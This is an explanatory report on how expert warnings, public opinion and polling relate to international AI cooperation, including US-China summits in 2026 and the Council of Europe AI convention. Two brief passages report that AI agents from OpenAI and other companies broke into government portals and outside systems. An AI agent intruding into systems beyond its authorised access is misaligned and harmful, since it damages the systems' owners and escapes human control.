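# How expert warnings and public opinion affect international cooperation on AI

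## What it means for opinion to change foreign policy

Governments cooperate on the risks of artificial intelligence through summits, joint statements, shared institutions and occasionally treaties. Since March 2023, scientists, company heads and religious leaders have asked them to cooperate more, and pollsters have found large majorities in favour of strong rules for AI. Some cooperation has followed, but it is much harder to establish whether the appeals caused it. Governments have their own reasons to talk to rivals about a dangerous technology, and a politician who quotes a worried scientist may have decided what to do long before.

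Most of the warnings concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Politicians asked to respond usually talk about "guardrails". The word covers any limit or safety requirement, from a voluntary promise to a statute, so a minister who supports guardrails has told the public very little about which policies to expect.

### Whose opinion

Elite opinion is the opinion of people with direct access to decisions or to those who make them, such as officials, legislators, company heads, leading scientists and senior clergy. Mass opinion is the opinion of the general public, which researchers know mostly through polls. Company heads are an awkward case because they warn about products they also sell, which an official can reasonably treat as a reason either to believe them or to doubt them.

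A policy entrepreneur puts time, reputation and sometimes money into getting governments to adopt a particular proposal. Someone who signs an open letter becomes one only by doing more, such as spending a year taking a draft agreement from ministry to ministry. Most case studies concern entrepreneurs who succeeded, so the literature probably makes the job look easier than it is.

With mass opinion the main complication is salience: how much an issue weighs with a person when voting or judging a government, as distinct from which side the person takes. A voter can want strict international rules on AI and still vote on the price of food. Salience is also awkward to measure. Pollsters often ask people to name the most important problem facing the country, and Off and Trastulli, in *Who prioritises what?*, point out that this question makes it hard to compare one person with another. (Somebody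 who answers "housing" may care a great deal about AI or not at all.)

Political scientists disagree about whether the importance people ascribe to an issue affects their political behaviour. Off and Trastulli take it as agreed that it does, while Leeper and Robison, in *More Important, but for What Exactly?*, give stated importance an "insignificant role" in vote decisions. "I care a lot about this" is therefore probably best treated as weak evidence of how somebody will vote. Campaigners also can't raise an issue's salience at will. Good Authority, a political science website, describes the research on deliberate efforts to do so as mixed, and notes that real events can shift public attention quickly whatever politicians say. Its example is Joe Biden's age, which became a pressing issue for many voters after one bad debate in June 2024.

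The opinion-policy gap is the difference between what a majority says it supports and what the government does. A gap alone does not show what caused it. Officials may not know what the public wants, or they may know but expect no penalty for ignoring it. They may also agree with the public but find that a foreign government will not agree to the policy.

### Who decides

Very few people run AI diplomacy between the United States and China. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) describes how a handful of senior officials prepared for the last meeting. Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke with the Chinese foreign minister, Wang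 Yi. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, dealt with Vice Premier He Lifeng on trade. Bessent also presented the plans for the AI dialogue. He was therefore responsible for both AI incidents and farm purchases, which matters for understanding what a government might concede on one issue to gain on another.

Legislatures have less power over foreign policy than over domestic policy. A government needs its legislature to pass a national AI law, but not to hold a dialogue with Beijing. Yun Sun, who directs the China programme at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told VOA that Congress can complicate the administration's policy through hearings, investigations and oversight, but that Trump's preferences and White House decisions would remain influential. A formal treaty does need the consent of two thirds of the Senate, but presidents often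 choose arrangements that require no vote. In Britain, ministers negotiate and sign treaties, and the House of Commons can hold up ratification but cannot rewrite the text.

The European Union gives its legislature more say over treaties. The EU could join the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, only with the European Parliament's consent. Members consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Even so, they could only accept or reject the finished text.

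### The outcome ladder

"Influence on policy" can mean anything from a line in a speech to a treaty. The outcome ladder therefore sorts outcomes into four levels by how much they commit a government: agenda, official wording, new institutions and binding commitments.

The agenda is what governments agree to talk about. In November 2026 Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). His remark put testing on the agenda but did not oblige anyone to test anything.

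Official wording is what governments say they believe or intend. After the Shenzhen meeting, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent reported an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, while the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control. Xi's statement is broader because it covers AI in general. Changes in wording can also be mostly branding. In September, for example, the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

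New institutions are bodies, regular meetings or channels that continue after a summit ends. Two examples are the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and the channel for reporting serious incidents. Announcing an institution is only the first step, though. VOA noted in mid-November that Bessent had not said whether the incident channel was working.

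Binding commitments, which a government accepts as law, rank highest. The Council of Europe (2026) calls its convention on AI the first legally binding international treaty of its kind, and counted 21 signatories in June 2026. Signing alone does not bind a state to the treaty's terms. The convention enters into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists Japan, Canada and Israel as having signed but not ratified.

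Governments do not have to move through the levels in order, and a higher level does not guarantee a more important result. The convention binds the parties that ratify it, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which are not closely related to the loss of control over advanced systems that concerned many of the scientists. A government can also accept one level and refuse the next. In September 2026, Trump agreed to the incident channel but said around the same time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

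### Testing a claim of influence

Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, faced the same problem in judging whether campaign groups had influenced environmental talks. They say a group has influence when it intentionally passes on information and that information changes what negotiators do. Attending the talks is not enough, and neither is getting an outcome the group wanted. Influence is hard to establish when there is what they call over-determination, where several causes were at work and any one of them might have produced the result alone.

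Researchers usually study single cases with process tracing, which tests a causal claim by checking dates, documents and rival explanations step by step. Mahoney, a political scientist who has written on the method's logic, says these tests can help establish that an initial event took place, that a later outcome occurred, and that the event caused the outcome. People arguing about AI diplomacy tend to prove that the event and the outcome happened but assume the causal link.

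Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes four tests for evidence, which differ in whether a claim must be rejected if it fails and whether passing is enough to confirm it. The hypothetical examples in the last column all concern the claim that a scientists' warning led a government to propose a summit.

| Test | If the claim passes | If it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more plausible | Slightly weaker | The minister met one of the signatories that spring |
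| Hoop | Still alive, not confirmed | Eliminated | Officials first discussed a summit after the warning |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat weaker, still alive | An internal memo gives the warning as the reason for the proposal |
| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, and its rivals eliminated | Eliminated | A full record of the decision, in which the warning is the only new consideration |

Collier illustrates the tests with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a guard dog stays quiet on the night a racehorse disappears. The silence suggests that the dog knew the visitor but does not prove who the visitor was, so it is a "straw in the wind". A minister's speech praising the scientists is about as weak as evidence, because politicians also cite experts to justify decisions they made for other reasons. Collier warns against applying the categories rigidly, since the same clue can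 count for more or less depending on what the researcher already knows.

He also discusses a related case, Nina Tannenwald's 1999 study, which argued that horror at the use of nuclear weapons in 1945 grew into a taboo that helped keep American leaders from using them again. On her account, the taboo began in public opinion and became a norm that policymakers themselves held. To support this, she had to show that the horror existed, how widespread it was, and that it amounted to a taboo, and then weigh it against other explanations for American restraint. Mass opinion can therefore plausibly shape security policy, but showing that it did so in a particular case takes a lot of evidence.

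For AI, three checks do most of the work, and every causal claim in the following sections has to face them.

A warning can only have caused a decision if it came first, so timing is a hoop test. The open letter of March 2023 cannot be why the Council of Europe's AI convention exists, even though the convention was adopted fourteen months later, in May 2024. A Council of Europe committee was already working on the treaty in 2022, and according to BABL AI, the treaty came out of years of negotiation. The letter might still have affected the later drafts. Somebody is always warning about AI, so some warning will precede any decision. A fair test therefore needs a particular warning, a particular decision and the earliest date on which officials took up the idea.

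*Would another cause explain the decision as well?* Scientists had warned for years about AI systems acting outside human control, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed on their incident channel. But AI agents built by OpenAI had also broken into an Australian government portal and several US government pages, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. An official who knew of the break-ins would hardly need an open letter to see why such a channel was useful. This explanation must also pass the first check, that officials knew in time. Ordinary summit politics could also explain the agreement, since leaders like to go home with a list of results, and the 2026 meetings also produced a framework for cutting tariffs and an extended trade truce.

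Governments with access to the same scientists have taken different positions on AI. In November 2026 Xi urged China and the United States to coordinate on AI risks, while Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of the technology, Veja reported. If expert warnings were enough to produce support for international rules, the two positions should have been closer. The warnings may still have had an effect, since each government might have been less cooperative without them. Countries also differ in many ways, which is why Collier wants comparisons between cases supported by evidence from within each case.

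### Why a later poll proves little

Suppose a president endorses an AI hotline with China in September and an October poll finds 70 per cent in favour. The public may favour the hotline because the president endorsed it, so the poll alone does not show that public opinion led to the endorsement.

People often form a view on an unfamiliar issue by taking an elite cue, a signal from a leader or party they trust. The best evidence that this happens outside the laboratory comes from Denmark. *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (Slothuus and Bisgaard, 2021) reports five surveys of the same people in 2010 and 2011, conducted in the hope that some party would change its position on welfare. During that period, major parties, including the prime minister's, reversed their positions on two programmes, backing reforms that cut unemployment insurance by half and abolished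 a popular early retirement scheme. Supporters of those parties moved towards the new position by about 15 percentage points compared with similar citizens whose party had not changed. Many went from opposing the cuts to backing them, and on one of the issues the surveys before and after were less than two months apart. People could expect to need these benefits. Few voters have a comparable stake in an AI hotline, so a party's cue might have more influence there, though the Danish data can't show whether it would.

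Experiments with real politicians also suggest that politicians can change voters' opinions. David Broockman and Daniel Butler worked with state legislators in the American Midwest, who sent randomly chosen constituents letters taking a position the recipient had earlier opposed. Kuipers, in *The Effect of Politicians’ Positions on Constituent Opinion in the U.S.*, summarises the two studies, which covered 395 voters in 2013 and 1,057 in 2014. The letters made people significantly more likely to support the legislator's position. In the second study, a letter that did little more than state the position had this effect, and the researchers found no evidence that an extensive justification had one. They also found little sign that voters punished legislators for disagreeing with them. Gabriel Lenz reached a similar conclusion from elections and political upheavals in his book *Follow the Leader?*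 According to Chicago Reference's summary, voters often pick a politician first and adopt the politician's views afterwards.

The October poll fits at least three explanations: the public influenced the president, the president influenced the public, or some event in August influenced both. Polls from before the announcement would help, especially if they followed the same people and separated the president's supporters from everyone else. If support for the policy jumped only among the president's supporters, that would suggest they took their view from the president. Even a solid majority a year earlier would show only that public opinion could have influenced the decision. Showing that it did would also require evidence from inside the government that someone looked at the polls and changed course.

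### Chronology, March 2023 to November 2026

- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- 1–2 November 2023: The United Kingdom hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- 17 May 2024: The Council of Europe adopts its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence.
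- 21–22 May 2024: South Korea and the United Kingdom host the AI Seoul Summit.
- 10–11 February 2025: France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing.
- 15 May 2026: The European Union ratifies the Council of Europe convention.
- September 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Washington and agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel.
- November 2026: The Republican Party suffers losses in the US midterm elections.
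- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen.

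## Why public support rarely decides foreign policy

Political scientists have argued for about a century over whether the public influences foreign policy. Nearly all their evidence comes from wars, trade and treaties, and most of it predates AI diplomacy. It is still relevant to AI because largely the same people decide whether to join an arms treaty and whether to open talks on AI.

### Can the public judge foreign policy?

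For a long time, the usual view was that public opinion should not guide foreign policy. The American journalist Walter Lippmann argued in the 1920s that ordinary citizens knew too little about distant events to hold useful opinions on them. Page and Jacobs recount in *A Disconnect Between Foreign Policymakers and the Public?* that by 1955 he was calling public opinion "a dangerous master of decisions when the stakes are life and death". In 1950, the political scientist Gabriel Almond proposed a "mood theory" in which Americans mostly ignored foreign affairs and then overreacted when a crisis forced them to pay attention. Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist of the period, thought governments should lead public opinion and never obey it.

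If Almond was right, the opinion-policy gap needs no further explanation. Officials would be ignoring polls because polls measured passing moods.

He seems to have been mostly wrong, and by 1960 he had softened the theory himself. Page and Jacobs draw on surveys that the Chicago Council on Foreign Relations, a research organisation, ran from 1974 to 2002. Americans wanted many of the same things throughout, such as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and protecting jobs. When their views did change, it was usually after a major event such as the end of the Cold War. They also drew distinctions that a moody public would be unlikely to draw, such as favouring humanitarian aid while opposing military aid.

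People who know little about a subject can still produce a sensible average, partly because random mistakes cancel out. If some people overestimate a threat and others underestimate it, the average may be about right. But this only works if people make their mistakes independently. If everybody has the same wrong idea, asking more people doesn't help, and Page and Jacobs concede that Americans have held gross misperceptions about foreign aid. People may well share mistakes about a new technology that most of them know from the same few headlines, so this defence of the public is probably weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons.

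### Cues from leaders and advice from experts

People can also make up for knowing little by borrowing opinions from those who know more. John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* gives the standard account of this. People pick up political messages roughly in proportion to how closely they follow the news, and reject those that clash with their existing loyalties, provided they know enough to notice the clash. They answer survey questions using whatever considerations come to mind first. The people who follow politics most closely should therefore move furthest towards the shared position if leaders of all parties agree, and furthest apart if the parties split.

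Adam Berinsky applied this idea to American wars from the Second World War to Iraq, arguing that public support depended more on whether the parties agreed about a war than on how the war was going. Alexandra Guisinger and Elizabeth Saunders found in 2017 that the effect of cues depends largely on whether the public has already divided along party lines. When it has, people care mainly about the speaker's party, but when it hasn't, the content of the message can persuade people in both parties. If this holds for AI, scientists have their best chance of persuading the public before AI becomes a party issue.

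Not everyone agrees that the public takes its views on foreign policy from leaders. *Multilateralism and the Use of Force* (2020) cites Zaller, Berinsky, and Guisinger and Saunders for this standard view, and Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff for the alternative. Kertzer and Zeitzoff argue that people also take cues from one another and apply their own general values, so they can form opinions on foreign policy when leaders are silent.

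Experts may influence officials without going through the public. The political scientist Peter Haas developed this argument in 1992 with the idea of an epistemic community, a network of specialists who agree on what causes a problem, how to judge evidence, and what governments should do. Officials facing an unfamiliar technical problem may not know which policy would serve their country's interests. They ask the specialists, whose answers partly define those interests.

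Haas's best-known example was pollution in the Mediterranean. Marine scientists and ecologists helped draw up a regional plan and took posts in national administrations. Governments where they gained influence, including Algeria's and Egypt's, came to support stronger controls. The posts matter a great deal to his argument because experts inside a ministry can influence decisions repeatedly, whereas an open letter reaches the minister once. Experts are also likely to have much less influence when they disagree with one another, since officials can then pick the advice they already wanted to hear.

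Public warnings may also have little effect on officials. *Multilateralism and the Use of Force* points out that officials generally know more than voters do, so an endorsement by an international organisation may inform the public but tell officials little new. The same could be true of a scientists' statement when the minister has had private briefings for a year.

### How far officials and the public disagree

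The most thorough attempt to measure the gap between the views of officials and the public is *The Foreign Policy Disconnect*, a book by Benjamin Page and Marshall Bouton. Page and Jacobs present its central evidence in a draft chapter. In each of eight surveys between 1974 and 2002, the Chicago Council asked the general public and a group of foreign policy leaders identically worded questions. The leaders included officials from the administration, the House and the Senate. This gave the researchers 1,153 direct comparisons. They counted a disagreement whenever the shares of officials and the public taking a position differed by at least 10 percentage points.

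Officials and the public disagreed on 73 per cent of the questions, by 20 points or more in over half of those cases. On 26 per cent of all the questions, majorities of officials and the public took opposite sides. Having one party in control of the whole government made almost no difference.

| Type of policy | Gap of 10 points or more | Opposing majorities |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 81% | 33% |
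| Defence | 70% | 28% |
| Diplomatic | 70% | 22% |

The diplomatic questions are the most similar to AI cooperation. In 2002, 75 per cent of the public wanted to take part in the Kyoto agreement on global warming, compared with 49 per cent of officials. The figures were 76 and 45 per cent for the International Criminal Court, and 80 and 56 per cent for the convention banning landmines. Only 16 per cent of officials called strengthening the United Nations a very important goal, compared with 58 per cent of the public.

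Support from the public and most officials is not enough if those who can veto a policy oppose it. Most of the officials surveyed, like the public, favoured the landmine convention, but the United States stayed out. Senators were 28 points less supportive than members of the House and 31 points less supportive than administration officials, and a treaty needs the Senate's approval.

These numbers have weaknesses. The surveyors interviewed only about 78 officials in a typical year, mostly middle-level ones and members of Congress, and chose them by position rather than at random. A random sample of 78 would have a margin of error of about 11 points on an evenly divided question, larger than the 10-point threshold for a disagreement. Chance alone would produce a "disagreement" on roughly one question in twelve even if officials and the public held identical views. That is far below 73 per cent,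 so sampling error can't explain the main finding.

These gaps can last for decades, with officials neither giving in to the public nor persuading it. Page and Jacobs followed six issues on which the gap had been especially large at some point, and on all six it was wider in 2002 than in 1974, though on two of them only slightly. On sending troops if North Korea invaded the South, officials and the public started with no gap and ended 51 points apart. Such gaps are also hard to explain with the theory of elite cues, because differences this large should not last so long if people simply adopted their leaders' views. Perhaps leaders rarely campaign on these subjects, or send mixed messages when they do, whereas the Danish voters who followed their parties on welfare cuts heard a clear message.

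### Are officials a different kind of person?

Joshua Kertzer thinks political scientists have exaggerated the differences between elites and the public. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), he attributes many of the gaps in attitudes to "basic compositional differences" rather than to elites' expertise. Officials tend to be older, richer, more educated and more often male than the public, and people with those traits hold somewhat different views whether or not they work in government.

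Kertzer also collected experiments that researchers had run on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and compared how much the same treatment affected each group. Guntermann and Lenz, in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, report that the effects differed significantly in only 19 of his 162 comparisons (11.7 per cent) after he corrected for the number of tests.

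This is compatible with the 73 per cent, because Page and Bouton compared what each group wanted, while Kertzer's experiments compared how each group reacted to new information. Two people can both become ten points more supportive of a treaty after hearing the same argument and remain thirty points apart. Many experiments on elites also have few participants, so some real differences will not have reached statistical significance. The two sides have fairly similar views on what causes the gaps. Page and Jacobs also think that officials and citizens differ mainly in values and interests, and they note that education had only modest effects on foreign policy views once the analysis accounted for people's other characteristics.

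This is mildly encouraging for anyone trying to persuade officials about AI. If officials reason much as other people do but start with different views, a good argument could bring them closer to the public's position, though perhaps not all the way. New arguments would probably have little effect if officials had special knowledge that made them discount warnings.

### Business, experts and the public compared

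Measuring a gap does not show whom officials listen to. The public might seem influential only because it sometimes wants the same thing as a powerful industry. To separate these influences, *Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?* (Jacobs and Page, 2005) used three decades of surveys of business leaders, labour leaders, foreign policy experts, officials and the public, and tried to predict officials' views from the views of all the other groups at once. This method attributes to the public only the part of officials' views that the other groups' views don't explain.

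In Jacobs and Page's analysis, internationally oriented business leaders had the strongest and most consistent influence on officials, followed by experts. Labour had a smaller effect. The public had considerably less influence, except under particular conditions, and in their later chapter Page and Jacobs describe its effect as "barely discernible". They also repeated the analysis with a time lag, which makes it less likely that officials were persuading these groups instead. The results were broadly similar for economic, military and diplomatic issues.

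The experts' second-place ranking fits Haas's theory, but Jacobs and Page warn that business may also influence the experts. This concern applies to AI, where companies employ many of the leading researchers and fund others.

Kertzer's argument suggests that business leaders, experts and officials might agree because they are similar people, without any group influencing another. They often went to the same universities and move between the same jobs. Using a time lag does little to rule this out, because the groups were already similar earlier. The study is good evidence that officials' views resemble those of business leaders much more than those of the public, but weaker evidence that business caused the resemblance.

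It also measured what officials said they wanted, not what the government did. *Corporate political power and US foreign policy, 1981–2002*, by King and Luther-Davies, covers outcomes on 295 foreign policy issues. The preferences of affluent citizens and of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York membership organisation and think tank, predicted those outcomes, but the preferences of business interest groups did not. King and Luther-Davies propose that companies also exert influence through foundations, think tanks and discussion groups. If so, counting only lobbyists' meetings will underestimate their influence.

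### Why a large majority can be worth half a vote

The most important reason politicians can ignore the public is probably that so few people base their vote on foreign policy. The invented numbers below illustrate how much this matters.

Suppose that 70 out of 100 voters favour a treaty and 30 oppose it. Suppose also that 5 per cent of supporters care enough to choose a candidate on the issue, compared with 10 per cent of opponents, since people who expect to lose something often care more. A politician who backs the treaty can then expect to gain 3.5 votes (5 per cent of 70) and lose 3 (10 per cent of 30), so a 40-point lead in the polls produces a net gain of only half a vote. That gain would disappear if just under 12 per cent of opponents voted on the issue.

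| What changes | Votes gained | Votes lost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5 | 3 | +0.5 |
| Support rises from 70 to 80 | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| Both sides become twice as likely to vote on it | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| Only supporters become twice as likely | 7 | 3 | +4 |
| Only opponents become twice as likely | 3.5 | 6 | −2.5 |

Converting another ten voters in every hundred would be a remarkable achievement, but it would gain a politician less than getting 3.5 existing supporters to take the issue seriously. Raising salience is also risky. An event that makes everyone care twice as much barely changes the balance, and one that mainly alarms opponents turns a popular treaty into a political liability.

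The real calculation is usually worse for the majority. The example assumes that the politician's rival takes the other side, but if both candidates back the treaty, or neither mentions it, voters can't use their vote to choose between positions on it. Some of the 3.5 would have voted for the politician anyway. The example also leaves out money. Page and Jacobs think the diffuse threat of punishment from voters often frightens politicians less than a specific threat from donors, party activists or businesses that might invest elsewhere. They add that the executive controls much of the information about what it does abroad, so voters may never learn that it went against their wishes.

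Still, officials can safely ignore public opinion only while few voters care about the issue. Lyndon Johnson's administration followed the polls closely during the Vietnam War and, according to Page and Jacobs, escalated against the preferences of most Americans, expecting to win them over later. It failed to do so and suffered serious political damage. Politicians who remember such cases may respond to what they think voters will care about in two years, which today's polls don't measure.

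### What politicians do when they see a poll

The surveys make the public look almost irrelevant. Experiments on politicians point the other way.

Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, asked members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, to consider a military crisis, and varied what they read about public opinion. Members who read that the public favoured using force were more willing to use it. Because the versions were assigned at random, this difference can't be due to lobbying or to politicians having persuaded the public first. Members also expected that going against the public would hurt them politically.

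The researchers also tested a second route, in which voters influence policy by choosing leaders who already agree with them. In experiments in Israel and the United States, voters chose between parties or candidates whose features varied at random. Security policy mattered about as much to their choices as economic policy did. This seems at odds with the low rates in the invented example. However, the hardest part of making a candidate's security policy salient is getting voters to see it, and the survey showed it to them.

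Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia ran a similar test on members of the British parliament, about Britain's military presence in the South China Sea. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) reports that seeing public polling influenced the members' views. This case is closer to AI diplomacy than a sudden attack is, since few British voters are likely to have been thinking about the South China Sea.

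Smetana and colleagues applied the method to nuclear weapons, where officials would seem least likely to care about polls. They asked British parliamentarians, and British and American government employees in policy roles, to imagine advising their national leader. In the first scenario, Iran had attacked their country's troops with nerve agents, killing at least 4,700 of them and 6,100 local civilians. The leader was choosing between a nuclear and a conventional response. Some participants read that 81 per cent of the public would support nuclear retaliation, and others read that support was low. Reading that support was high made all the groups more willing to back a nuclear strike and more likely to think that their country would carry one out.

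In the second scenario, where North Korea had already used a nuclear weapon, public opinion affected the British government employees but had no statistically significant effect on the parliamentarians or the Americans. Officials may have felt they already knew what the situation required. In the third scenario, participants found an Indian nuclear threat against Pakistan more credible when the Indian public supported it. Foreign governments might likewise trust a promise more if the public in the country making it approves, which would help cooperation, but the experiment tested only a threat.

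Politicians respond to polls in experiments, even though the surveys show officials out of step with the public for decades. One difference is that experimenters tell the politicians what the public thinks, while outside experiments politicians often get this wrong. For its 2004 study, the Chicago Council asked foreign policy leaders where the public stood on eleven issues. According to Page and Jacobs, the leaders correctly identified the majority's view on only two. Most of them greatly underestimated support for several measures, including the International Criminal Court and the Kyoto agreement. Officials who believe that the public dislikes international agreements may think they are respecting its wishes when they refuse to join one.

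Sending politicians polls may not correct their mistaken beliefs about public opinion. Steven Kull and I. M. Destler found that members of Congress tended to hold on to such beliefs even when they saw surveys from their own districts. A politician risks nothing by believing a hypothetical poll about a hypothetical crisis, but a real poll usually comes from somebody who wants something, and a politician who wants to doubt it will find a reason to.

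The experiments also leave out most of the other influences on foreign policy. Participants faced no pressure from donors and no foreign government that refused to sign an agreement. Most of the scenarios concerned the use or threat of force, which voters notice much more than testing standards. Politicians therefore seem willing to follow public opinion when they know what it is and face few other constraints, but these conditions probably rarely occur together.

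### When opinion should matter

If these studies are roughly right, public opinion should change a government's foreign policy when most of the following are true:

1. Enough supporters would vote on the issue to outweigh the opponents who would. If a government acts while salience is low, something other than votes probably moved it.
2. Voters can tell the candidates or parties apart on the issue.
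3. The people deciding knew what the public wanted before they decided, and believed it.
4. No organised group with a large stake and good access is on the other side. Where business and the public want different things, Jacobs and Page give reason to bet on business, so a clear win for the public would count heavily against their account.

Expert warnings work differently, and should matter most when:

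1. Officials are unsure which policy serves their own interests. Warnings should have more effect just after a surprise than after the government has settled on a strategy.
2. The experts broadly agree with one another.
3. Some of them have posts in government or regular access to it. An obscure adviser in the right ministry should then achieve more than a famous signatory outside it.

Neither kind of opinion can do much if a foreign government or a third of the Senate refuses to agree. The conditions should also become harder to meet at each step up the outcome ladder. A leader risks very little by giving a speech or adding a line to a communiqué, so a little pressure may be enough to produce either. A binding commitment can make a company lose money or a country lose its lead, which gives opponents a reason to fight it. Appeals that meet only one or two of the conditions should therefore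 affect what governments discuss much more often than what they bind themselves to do.

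## What polls find about international AI rules

Pollsters have asked Americans many questions about AI but very few about international rules for it. At least five organisations ran national polls on AI between mid-September and early October 2026, after AI agents operated by OpenAI and other companies had broken into outside systems and some industry leaders had called for a slower pace. The pollsters mostly asked what American companies and the US government should do, so the answers are only limited evidence of what people would think of a treaty or a joint pause with China.

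### How worried people are

In late September, 73 per cent of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent were somewhat concerned.

Other pollsters have asked about similar dangers and got much lower numbers. *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (Reuters, 2023) reports an early Reuters/Ipsos poll. In September 2026, the research company Public First ran a survey for Politico of more than 2,000 people each in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Irtafax (2026), a Ukrainian news site, gives the results. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a survey of 3,008 registered American voters for the magazine The Argument.

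| What respondents said | Who and when | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | US adults, September 2026 | 73% |
| AI could threaten civilisation | Americans, May 2023 | 61% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Six countries, September 2026 | 55–65% |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | US voters, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | Six-country average, September 2026 | 12% |

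These answers are consistent, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 per cent can be very concerned about it and still think it unlikely. But the 73 per cent is not the share of Americans who expect a catastrophe.

People also worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting alone. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found more concern about human misuse. The two fears call for different international rules. A government worried about misuse might want limits on who can use a powerful model, while one worried about losing control might want limits on building it.

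### Rules at home

Support for domestic regulation is very high however pollsters ask about it. Quinnipiac University found that 91 per cent of Americans thought it important for the country to establish guardrails. "Guardrails" can mean almost anything, so a more informative result is that 86 per cent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9 per cent were opposed.

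That question got 86 per cent support while mentioning one drawback, slower development. For most respondents this was hardly a drawback, since 77 per cent in the same poll wanted companies to slow down or stop anyway. A question that mentioned lost jobs, higher prices or a Chinese military lead would be a harder test.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control, and about as many thought it should prioritise protecting American workers. A year earlier, 68 per cent of Americans wanted the government to regulate AI for public safety (Ipsos, *Most Americans support government regulation of AI*, 2025). Europeans seem to have similar views. Social Europe's summary of a survey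 in nine countries describes a demand for "rules, not bans".

There is less agreement about who should write the rules. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported little consensus on this in a Fox News poll. Americans seem fairly sure they don't want AI companies to write them, since 74 per cent told Quinnipiac University they had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

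American policy at the time was much weaker than what the 86 per cent supported. Trump and a group of technology executives had just agreed on voluntary measures, including independent evaluations of models, without any new binding federal rules, according to Sada El-Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Foreign governments' refusal to cooperate does not explain this gap, because the United States could require safety standards at home without their agreement.

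### Slow down, pause or stop

Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected the exact wording of five polls about the pace of AI. Depending on the poll, 55 to 77 per cent of respondents thought AI was moving too fast, or wanted companies to slow down or stop.

| Poll (2026) | Sample | Answer counted | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
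| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | US companies should slow down or stop | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | US companies should slow down or stop until someone can evaluate safety | 77% | Not published | Not published |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI in the US is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
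| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |

CBS News and Quinnipiac asked similar questions about a week apart and got very different answers. In the CBS poll, 12 per cent wanted companies to stop development and 37 per cent wanted them to keep the current pace. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 per cent wanted them to stop and 14 per cent wanted them to keep the current pace. The margins of error were 2.5 and 3.5 points, so chance can't explain differences this large.

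The wording probably explains much of it. Quinnipiac's options for stopping and for slowing down both ended with the words "until their safety can be evaluated", while CBS gave no reason and no end date. Quinnipiac therefore made the slowdown sound temporary and also supplied an argument for it. Some of the 77 per cent may simply have wanted companies to test their models. (Events in the week between the two polls could account for some of the difference too.)

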